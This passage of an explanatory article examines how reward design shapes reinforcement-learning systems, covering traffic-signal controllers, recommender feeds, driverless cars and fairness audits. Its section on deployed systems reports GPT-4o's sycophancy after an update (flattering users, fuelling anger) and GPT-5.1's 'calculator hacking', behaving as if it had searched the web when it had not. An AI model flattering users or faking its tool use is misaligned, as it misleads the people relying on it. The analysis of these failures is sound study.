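| Average speed and pedestrian waiting time | 7.6 s | 16 s |
| Throughput, equal weights | 18.7 s | 24 s |
| Throughput, 95% of the weight on pedestrians | 26.3 s | 101 s |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.9 s | 196 s |
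| Conventional controller | 10.6 s | 38 s |

Under the equally weighted delay reward, the controller almost certainly stopped letting pedestrians cross at all. Their average wait was 14 minutes, and it was identical at all three traffic levels the researchers tried. A run lasts 30 minutes, so pedestrians who arrived at a steady rate and never crossed would have waited about 15 minutes on average by the end.

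It also had the shortest vehicle wait of the 30, so anyone comparing the controllers on vehicle delay alone would have picked it. Moving the weight towards pedestrians cut their wait to 26 seconds and added about 1.5 seconds to each vehicle's wait.

Equal weights in a reward formula don't produce equal treatment, and a larger weight does not reliably help the people it is meant for. Under the throughput reward, giving pedestrians 95% of the weight made their average wait four times as long. Rewards based on queue length and average speed needed no weight tuning, which Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton consider a major practical advantage because weights tuned for one junction may not suit another.

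The controller also received less information about pedestrians than about vehicles. It received the occupancy of each traffic lane, but for pedestrians only whether somebody had pressed the button, so it could not distinguish one person from a whole school class.

A smaller problem is that the paper's printed formula for the average-speed reward adds pedestrians' waiting time instead of subtracting it, which would reward the controller for making them wait. The short waits suggest that this is a misprint and that the code was right, but someone reviewing the design from the formula alone could not confirm this.

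Both Manchester papers report that controllers from this work later managed real traffic. Neither gives results from the street, including how long pedestrians waited at the real junction, so the waits above are simulator predictions.

### Buses, left turns and small flows

When traffic includes buses, the designer of a reward has to decide whether to count vehicles or people. Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels*, simulated a bridge where four lanes narrow to one. Of the human-driven vehicles, 10% were motorcycles and 5% were public buses. The reward was the number of vehicles that had left the bridge in the last ten seconds, so a bus with 40 passengers counted the same as a motorcycle.

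Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, took the opposite approach and gave buses their own controller. The controller takes over a simulated junction when a bus approaches. Its reward is the negative of the bus's delay, with further penalties, including one for long queues on the side street. With traffic at 95% of the junction's capacity, it cut bus travel time by about 21%. Delay on the side street rose slightly, while through traffic on the main road benefited slightly because it shared the bus's green light.

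How often buses appear in training also matters. Kwesiga and colleagues note that, to give the program enough practice, most earlier studies simulated far more buses than a real route has, and that this may teach it to penalise other traffic unnecessarily. They used one bus every 15 minutes and switched the bus controller off between buses.

Kwesiga and colleagues' controller for ordinary traffic shows that some drivers on the main road can lose out too. Its main reward is based on the average delay of all vehicles. With the junction at 60% of capacity, it reduced delay for through traffic on the main road and for both side-street movements, compared with a conventional controller, but cars turning left off the main road waited longer. These cars made up about a tenth of the traffic on their approach, and the researchers attribute the result to the controller favouring the largest flows.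 The reward also penalised long queues on the side streets but not in the turning lane. That may not explain the difference, because the researchers found that the penalties mainly made training faster.

A reward can also favour the road with less traffic. Villarreal and colleagues simulated a junction without traffic lights, with 1,333 vehicles an hour on one road and 500 on the other. Vehicles on the quieter road had to find gaps to cross. The program controlled a fifth of the cars on the busy road. Its reward penalised average delay and subtracted another 0.2 for every stationary vehicle, and most stationary vehicles were on the quieter road. The controlled cars learned to slow down briefly and let others cross. The queue on the quieter road fell from five vehicles to three, and average speed rose from 3.5 to about 4.8 m/s.

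### Measuring fairness

Since an average can improve while a few people wait much longer, some researchers put fairness into the reward or measure it separately, but they define it in different ways. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) distinguishes two versions. Under delay-based fairness, as few vehicles as possible should have a long wait, whichever road they are on. Under throughput-based fairness, each traffic flow should get a guaranteed share of service, in proportion to a weight chosen for it. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) collects definitions from earlier work, including the longest delay of any vehicle, the variation in waiting times, and the variation in delay as a share of each vehicle's travel time.

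These definitions can rank the same plans differently. If every driver waits five minutes, the variation is zero, so a controller could improve its score by delaying the main road until its drivers wait as long as those on the side street. The longest delay doesn't have that fault, but it depends on a single vehicle and is the same whether one other driver or fifty waited nearly as long.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) uses two measures for the worst-off vehicles. The 99th-percentile wait is the time that only 1% of vehicles exceed, and "maximum starvation" is the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. The percentile is less sensitive to outliers, so it can miss a small group. In the invented example, the six side-street cars an hour are 0.4% of the traffic. If they never get a green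 light, the 99th-percentile wait is still zero. Maximum starvation would reveal the problem because it is calculated separately for each approach.

Neither measure helps people the system does not detect. The controller built by Kwesiga and colleagues needs a count of the vehicles in each lane within 800 feet of the junction. They note that current roadside sensors may not provide this count, but that vehicles broadcasting their positions might do so in future. In the simulation, every vehicle is visible. On a real street that relied on such broadcasts, the controller would not count cyclists or older cars without transmitters, so their waits would be missing from the reward and from any fairness score that used the same data.

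## What has gone wrong in deployed systems

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in simulators, where researchers know the reward and can change it. There is much less evidence from systems in public use. To trace a harm to an objective, an investigator has to know what the developer trained the system to maximise and show that the harmful behaviour scored well on it. Ideally, the investigator would also retrain the system with a different reward and see whether the behaviour goes away. Outsiders can rarely do any of this, so the best-documented cases are ones a company chose to explain, and the clearest of those involve chatbots.

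### A chatbot that flattered its users

GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, became sycophantic after OpenAI updated it in late April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

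OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using weighted reward signals for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

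Adding a reward signal can change which answer scores highest, even if the original signal is unchanged. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so the honest answer ranks first. A second signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the designer adds this signal at half weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05. The ranking reverses at any weight above 0.4, so a designer who tried only 0.3 would not have seen the problem.

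OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Somebody who gets warm approval for a bad plan may click thumbs-up straight away and regret the plan a month later. The thumbs signal therefore uses the wrong measure, approval instead of benefit, and makes an error of scope by recording that approval over too short a period.

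### Why the tests passed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also the source of the new reward. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on them whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

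Experts at OpenAI also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It chose to rely on the good metrics despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

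OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

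This is the strongest case of a harmful reward in a widely used product, but the evidence does not isolate the reward as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI described its explanation of how they combined as an "early assessment". Restoring the old version removed all the changes, so the recovery shows that the update caused the problem but not which part of the update was responsible. Neither account reports a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. The accounts also mention risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, but they do not estimate how many people were harmed.

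### Goblins and pretend searches

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) diagnosed a less serious problem more thoroughly. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

The main clue was that the goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

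The trainers applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet the model's mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI says that a rewarded habit can spread to other behaviour, and that some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, were then used to train it further. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its mentions of goblins increased again although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

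The evidence linking the behaviour to a reward is stronger in this case than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified one signal and measured what it favoured. The behaviour did almost no harm. But the reward for a playful style, which sounds harmless, affected users who had never asked for that style and a model that was never offered with it.

The third OpenAI case involves deception, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this "calculator hacking" and class it as a new form of reward hacking. An earlier OpenAI article by Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025), *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the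 web tool. OpenAI now tests new models for this behaviour.

The behaviour persisted in later models. In samples of real ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues measured about 11 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4. These rates are approximate because another language model counted the cases. The rates are low, but a user who trusts an answer because the model appears to have looked it up has no easy way to notice the behaviour.

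### Feeds that optimise engagement

Recommender systems, which choose the videos and posts that people see, have a much longer record than chatbots. YouTube used to rank videos largely by how likely people were to click on them. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explains that this often promoted deceptive videos that viewers did not finish. YouTube switched to watch time in 2012. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021) reports that views immediately fell by 20%, which gives some idea of how many clicks the old measure had encouraged for their own sake.

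Watch time is also a flawed measure because people can spend an evening on videos they later wish they had skipped. YouTube therefore began surveying viewers and giving credit for time spent on videos they rated four or five stars out of five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this kind of repeated correction.

Much of this was not reinforcement learning. The system that Covington and colleagues describe ranks videos by how long it predicts somebody will watch them, but it does not learn from the longer-term consequences of showing them. People often miss this distinction in public debate, where they call both kinds of system "the algorithm".

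| System | What it optimises | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranking, described in 2016 | Expected watch time for each video | No |
| Facebook notifications, described in 2018 | User activity, less a cost for each notification | Yes |
| YouTube candidate selection, described in 2019 | User activity over the following hours | Yes |
| Twitter's main feed, code published in 2023 | Weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other reactions | No |

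The best-described example of a deployed system is YouTube's from 2019. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues) describes a policy trained to pick from millions of videos. Its reward added up what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours. In a live test, the main improvement raised viewing time by 0.85%, a large gain for a site of that size. The researchers did not test whether viewers were better off. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gain in activity from Facebook's notifications.

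A weight that looks harmless can shape a feed. In the spring 2023 version of Twitter's code, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, so one reply, whether furious or friendly, counted as much as 27 likes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had audited that feed shortly before, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the tweets the system chose for each user with the newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The engagement-based feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Re-ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced the angry and hostile material, but may have strengthened echo chambers. The re-ranking comes close to the ideal test because it changes the objective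 and keeps the supply of tweets the same.

It is harder to establish whether such feeds change what people think. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, so removing the engagement objective was not a clear improvement.

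Two newer experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to increase or decrease the amount of hostile political content people saw for ten days. This shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 users to a feed with the algorithm on or off for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. A test that only switches the algorithm off, as the Facebook one did, could therefore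 miss an effect that has already happened.

There is fairly good evidence that ranking for engagement promotes misleading or hostile material, but the evidence that this harms people's attitudes is mixed, and the measured effects are small. None of these experiments isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. A plain prediction system with a poor target can produce the same kind of feed, so these cases support a general concern about proxies more than a specific one about reinforcement learning.

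### What companies disclose about learned driving

*Learning to Drive in a Day*, by Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve, describes a 2018 experiment in which a real car learned to follow a lane through reinforcement learning. The car drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road, and its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. This reward is easy to understand, but it measures only progress and leaves everything else to the safety driver's judgement.

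Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published research closer to commercial driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to imitate more than 100,000 miles of human driving, then used reinforcement learning with simple penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In the hardest simulated scenarios, this reduced failures by over 38% compared with imitation alone. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo also says it uses reinforcement learning in simulation to help improve its driving software.

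Tesla has disclosed less about its use of reinforcement learning than the chipmaker Nvidia. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (2026), a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage in the network's training. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that explains its decisions in words and is rewarded for the quality of the explanation and for whether the car's movements match it.

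These disclosures show that commercial driving software uses some reinforcement learning. They don't give the reward functions, including weights, discount factors and end conditions, used for cars now on the road, so outsiders can't run the break-even test on them. The Interstate 24 trial is unusual because its researchers published the reward and a list of earlier versions that failed.

### The rolling stop

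The clearest case of a road hazard that came from the definition of the task involves no learning error at all. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of Full Self-Driving could roll through stop signs. According to the report that Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the feature applied at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. If the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, it could carry on without stopping, provided that:

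- the owner had switched the feature on;
- the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- it had a good enough view of the junction;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

American law requires a full stop at stop signs, but many human drivers roll through them. Tesla's engineers decided that its cars could do the same under conditions they considered safe. The regulator objected that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla agreed to disable the feature with a software update and said it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with it.

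Tesla wrote this behaviour into the software and offered it as a setting, so the cars were not exploiting a loophole, as they would be in reward hacking. They would have passed a test against their specification. The disagreement was over whether a company may let its cars break a traffic law to save drivers a few seconds. A designer makes the same choice when setting the penalty for an offence in a reward function. The hazard certainly came from what the designers intended, but the documented harm is a risk and a breach of the law, not an injury.

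### Waymo and the closed freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

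The department's complaint cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective steps already taken. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes that the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Waymo replied that the construction incident had involved no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in its other cities. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second such halt in a year. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

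A reward for progress could lead a car to drive through a closure instead of waiting behind it, for example if the penalty for waiting grew over time. But the public facts fit at least two other explanations equally well.

| Possible fault | What happens in the car | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | It detects the cones, but not that together they close the road | What the car detected, and when |
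| Planning | It recognises the closure, but its map is out of date or it finds no other path in time | The paths it considered |
| Objective | It recognises the closure and has another path, but gives a higher score to driving in | The score of each path |

An observer outside the car can't tell these three explanations apart. The incident with the patrol cars is also hard to interpret. Passing slow vehicles is normal on a freeway, so the car may have failed to recognise a police manoeuvre, or recognised it and given it too little weight. Repeated incidents after a software fix don't identify the cause either, since a fix can fail for any of these reasons.

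Press reports have tended to attribute the problem to perception. Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway* (2026) gives that diagnosis of the June recall in its headline. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that experts wonder why the roads that should have been easiest seem to be the hardest. A failure to detect cones would need a different repair from a failure to respond to them correctly, because better detection would not help a car that had already seen the cones.

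In an earlier accident, internal records showed how a perception error and a written rule combined to injure someone, which video alone would not have shown. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, working with the company's data, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Somebody had written a rule that the car should clear the road after a side collision, and following it made the injury much worse.

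### An injury record beside a ban

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

The record is compatible with the ban because a car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody adds miles to the total but no injuries. The incidents that led to the ban would, if anything, slightly improve the figure. Waymo also opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and most of the miles probably come from city streets. The average is therefore weak evidence of how the cars behave around freeway roadworks, where a rare mistake could kill a worker.

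Commercial robotaxis crash far less often than would have been acceptable under the older reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested, so the driving rewards in research papers are limited evidence about deployed systems. The robotaxis' designers may use better rewards, or the safety checks around the learned policy may prevent most of the bad driving that a poor reward would encourage. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes without seeing the reward and the logs.

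### Documented road harms and simulated ones

As far as public records show, nobody has traced a road injury to a faulty reward function. Three problems are documented. Tesla chose to have its cars make rolling stops. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it misjudged the collision and then followed a fixed rule. Waymo's cars entered closed roads, and the cause is not public.

The road failures that clearly come from a reward, such as the blocked on-ramp, are all simulated. The Interstate 24 team found its early faults in simulation and changed the reward before the cars drove on the highway, which is one encouraging sign. Other companies presumably do the same, so the most obvious failures would be fixed before they could happen on the road and be recorded.

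The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because the people who could identify one mostly work for the companies concerned. OpenAI needed its own training data to find the source of the goblins, months after users began noticing them. A car that waits a little too long at a side street, or brakes a little too late for the driver behind, would leave much less evidence.

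## Why checks on outputs miss risks in the task definition

Crash records, accuracy scores and bias audits all judge a system by what it produces. Gilbert and colleagues argue that such checks are less adequate for reinforcement learning than for the rest of machine learning. They ran no experiments. Their argument starts from how reinforcement learning works and goes roughly like this:

1. An auditor can compare a supervised model's answers with the right ones. Reinforcement learning offers no right answers to compare with, only the designer's task specification.
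2. The specification simplifies the place where the system will operate. A policy can be the best possible one for the specification and still be wrong for the real road.
3. The policy acts again and again, and its actions change the situations that come later. Some of these changes affect people whom the specification leaves out.
4. A fixed pass mark, such as an accuracy threshold, covers only what somebody thought to measure, and evaluators are likely to overlook what the designer overlooked.
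5. Somebody therefore has to examine the design choices before deployment, and keep checking them afterwards.

The argument depends heavily on evaluators sharing the designer's blind spots. That is a claim about people more than about reinforcement learning, and it is often false. For example, a city that measures how long pedestrians wait will notice long waits whether or not the reward includes pedestrians. Gilbert and colleagues object to relying exclusively on evaluation after deployment, not to using it.

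### Three kinds of feedback

Much of the argument depends on feedback, meaning the ways a system's actions affect what it later observes or does. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

Control feedback operates within a single run. When a car's sensors detect that the gap ahead is shrinking, the car brakes, then eases off as the sensors measure the new gap. The policy doesn't change. A thermostat works the same way.

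Behavioural feedback operates across runs, when the learning algorithm uses the results of past actions to adjust the policy. The policy's own choices produced those results, so they aren't a neutral sample of traffic. For example, if the car never tries a tight merge, the results contain no evidence about tight merges.

Exogenous feedback passes through parts of the world that the specification leaves out. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a summary of the same work, gives the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks. Its design treats the supply of articles as fixed, but editors respond to it by writing clickbait headlines. Drivers might likewise learn that a driverless car always gives way and start cutting in front of it.

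A check on individual outputs can miss three kinds of problem. It judges each action without considering how the situation arose, so it will approve a car's hard braking to avoid a cyclist even if the car's own lane change caused the emergency two seconds earlier. If the policy keeps learning, the version on the road in June may differ from the one that passed in March. Even a policy that doesn't change can become unsuitable as other people adapt to it.

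### Four design choices

Gilbert and colleagues attach a named risk to each of four choices that a designer makes.

| Choice | Driving example | Named risk |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon: how far ahead the system plans | Reacting to a stop sign, or planning a route across a city | Inappropriate flow |
| Rewards: what counts as success | Rewarding a car for not hitting things, since nobody has a perfect definition of driving | Reward hacking |
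| Information: what the system observes | Using only the distance to other vehicles at a four-way stop | Regulatory capture |
| Number of learning agents | A fleet of cars that learn from and respond to one another | Goodhart's law |

The horizon affects what data a car needs as well as how smoothly it brakes. A car that only has to stay in its lane needs to know about road markings and nearby vehicles, while one that plans across a city needs data about traffic miles away and perhaps about where people are going. Collecting that data could lead to "inappropriate flow", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of information moving between people or organisations in ways that break the norms under which somebody first shared it. The horizon can also change the city's costs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI mentions new signs, special lanes and variable tolls, which a city might need for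 one horizon and not another even though the objective is still to minimise travel time.

The white paper illustrates the risk in rewards with a maze that the agent goes around instead of through. A car that stops on the on-ramp to raise average speed is a better example for traffic.

Leaving out information makes a policy easier to train. At a four-way stop, human drivers use horns, hand gestures and where a pedestrian is looking. One car that ignores all of these is a nuisance, but a large fleet of them could force everyone else to behave in ways that the cars' sensors can read. Gilbert and colleagues quote Andrew Ng, then on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who proposed asking people "to be lawful and considerate" instead of building cars that could handle every odd thing a pedestrian might do. They compare this with the history of jaywalking, when pedestrians largely gave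 up the street to cars.

"Regulatory capture" usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. Gilbert and colleagues stretch the term to cover a road authority that redesigns its streets to suit one company's sensors. That could happen, but besides a design choice it would require a dominant company and a compliant authority.

Training several agents together creates a problem because each one adapts to the others. Self-driving cars might fit in with existing traffic or reorganise it around themselves, and if their goal is to minimise travel time, they could crowd out the remaining human drivers. Gilbert and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market.

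The typology pairs choices with risks only loosely. The blocked on-ramp, for example, depends on a faulty reward, heavy traffic and how many cars the policy controls, so it fits at least two rows of the table. The typology is more useful as a list of questions to ask a designer than as a theory of which mistake causes which harm.

### What a hiring audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what a check on outputs looks like when a government requires one. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a ban on using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines the two main calculations for a tool that selects candidates:

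selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

These rows come from a worked example in the notice. The first two compare the sexes. The last three combine sex with race or ethnicity, and white men are the most selected group.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
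| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Men and women fare almost equally, but the gaps are larger in the combined categories. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating. The last group's ratio is just below 0.8, but the group has only 17 applicants, and one more selection would have raised its ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one.

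The law sets no pass mark and, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although separate laws against discrimination still apply.

The audits have been weak in practice. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) collected 116 of them and found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53%. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and if all those applicants had belonged to the group under examination, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Some auditors used randomly generated scores in place of real ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

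Better data and enforcement would fix many of these faults, but the audit would still measure only who gets selected. The required ratios would not show whether those people turn out to be good at the job, or whether applicants have begun filling their CVs with words that earn a high score. For discrimination, counting decisions is still a sensible place to start, because an unfair rejection is itself a harm that the audit should count.

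### The same audit for a cautious car

Suppose an auditor applies this method to a driverless car. The auditor reviews 10,000 manoeuvres near pedestrians and finds 9,950 acceptable (99.5%), then reviews 10,000 near cyclists and finds 9,900 acceptable (99.0%). The impact ratio is 0.995. The car treats both groups well and almost equally.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a car could learn to drive so defensively that it destabilises the traffic around it while remaining physically safe itself. An invented example shows why the audit would miss this. Suppose human drivers follow one another 1.8 seconds apart, so a lane carries 3,600 ÷ 1.8 = 2,000 vehicles an hour. The driverless cars leave 3 seconds, which no auditor would object to. If they make up a share p of the traffic, the lane can carry

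3,600 ÷ (1.8 + 1.2p) vehicles an hour.

The table assumes that 1,800 vehicles an hour want to use the lane.

| Driverless share | Impact ratio in the audit | Capacity per hour | Queue after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 1,987 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 1,875 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.995 | 1,667 | 133 |
| 50% | 0.995 | 1,500 | 300 |

A queue forms once driverless cars exceed a sixth of the traffic, but the policy and the audit result are the same in every row of the table. No single manoeuvre is at fault, and the drivers in the queue may be a kilometre behind the nearest driverless car, so they don't appear in any of the manoeuvres under review. Reviewing ten times as many manoeuvres would make the audit result more precise but wouldn't change it.

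Someone who read the specification could notice that the reward penalises small gaps and has no term for the traffic behind. That would be a good reason to ask, before the first such car was on the road, what happens when there are many of them. But they couldn't work out the one-sixth threshold from the reward function alone, because that takes measurements of how closely people drive and how many want to use the lane.

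### Prediction has a target too

Designers can also choose a bad target for a supervised model, so the contrast with ordinary machine learning is less sharp than Gilbert and colleagues' summary suggests. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, unequal access to care meant that white patients tended to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients. Black patients were therefore less likely to be selected than white patients with the same level of need.

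Suppose a program admits patients who are predicted to cost more than $5,000 next year. Of two equally sick patients, one will cost $6,000 and the other will cost $4,000 because it is harder for them to see a doctor. Even if the program predicts both costs perfectly, it will turn away the second patient, who needs care just as much. An accuracy check would find nothing wrong. In the real case, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a reliable measure, and that such faults can stay hidden if ethical review begins only after training.

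Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures.

The researchers found the bias by examining outputs. They compared how ill patients with the same risk score were, using health records instead of costs. An output check can therefore expose a bad target if it uses a measure other than the target. The hard part is knowing which measure to use and having the data.

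Ordinary decisions can also have delayed effects that a fairness audit misses. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues showed this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Dean later co-wrote the white paper. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Someone who repays with probability p can expect a change of

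75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

points, which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only when p is above 0.8, so its borrowers gain on average. Now suppose a rule requires equal approval rates for two groups, and to comply, the bank starts lending to people in one group who have a p of 0.6. The impact ratio rises to 1.00. Each of the new borrowers can expect to lose 15 points, which makes their next loan harder to get.

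Requiring equal approval rates doesn't always harm borrowers. Lending to people with a 0.7 probability of repayment would raise their scores by 7.5 points on average, and the bank would have turned them down without the rule. Whether the rule helps or harms depends on how far it extends lending to people less likely to repay, which can't be determined from approval rates alone. This example involves a single round of decisions and their consequences, not reinforcement learning.

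Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. For example, a navigation app might predict travel time on a side street that takes 10 minutes when it is quiet. A low forecast attracts drivers, who slow the street down. Suppose a forecast of T minutes leads to a real time of 20 − 0.5T minutes. A forecast of 10 then leads to a real time of 15. The company retrains the app on that result, so it forecasts 15, fewer drivers come and the trip takes 12.5. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at about 13.3 minutes, where it equals the real time.

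An accuracy check would now show no error in the app's forecast, although the street is busier than it was before anyone made a forecast. The check also doesn't account for the street's residents. Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

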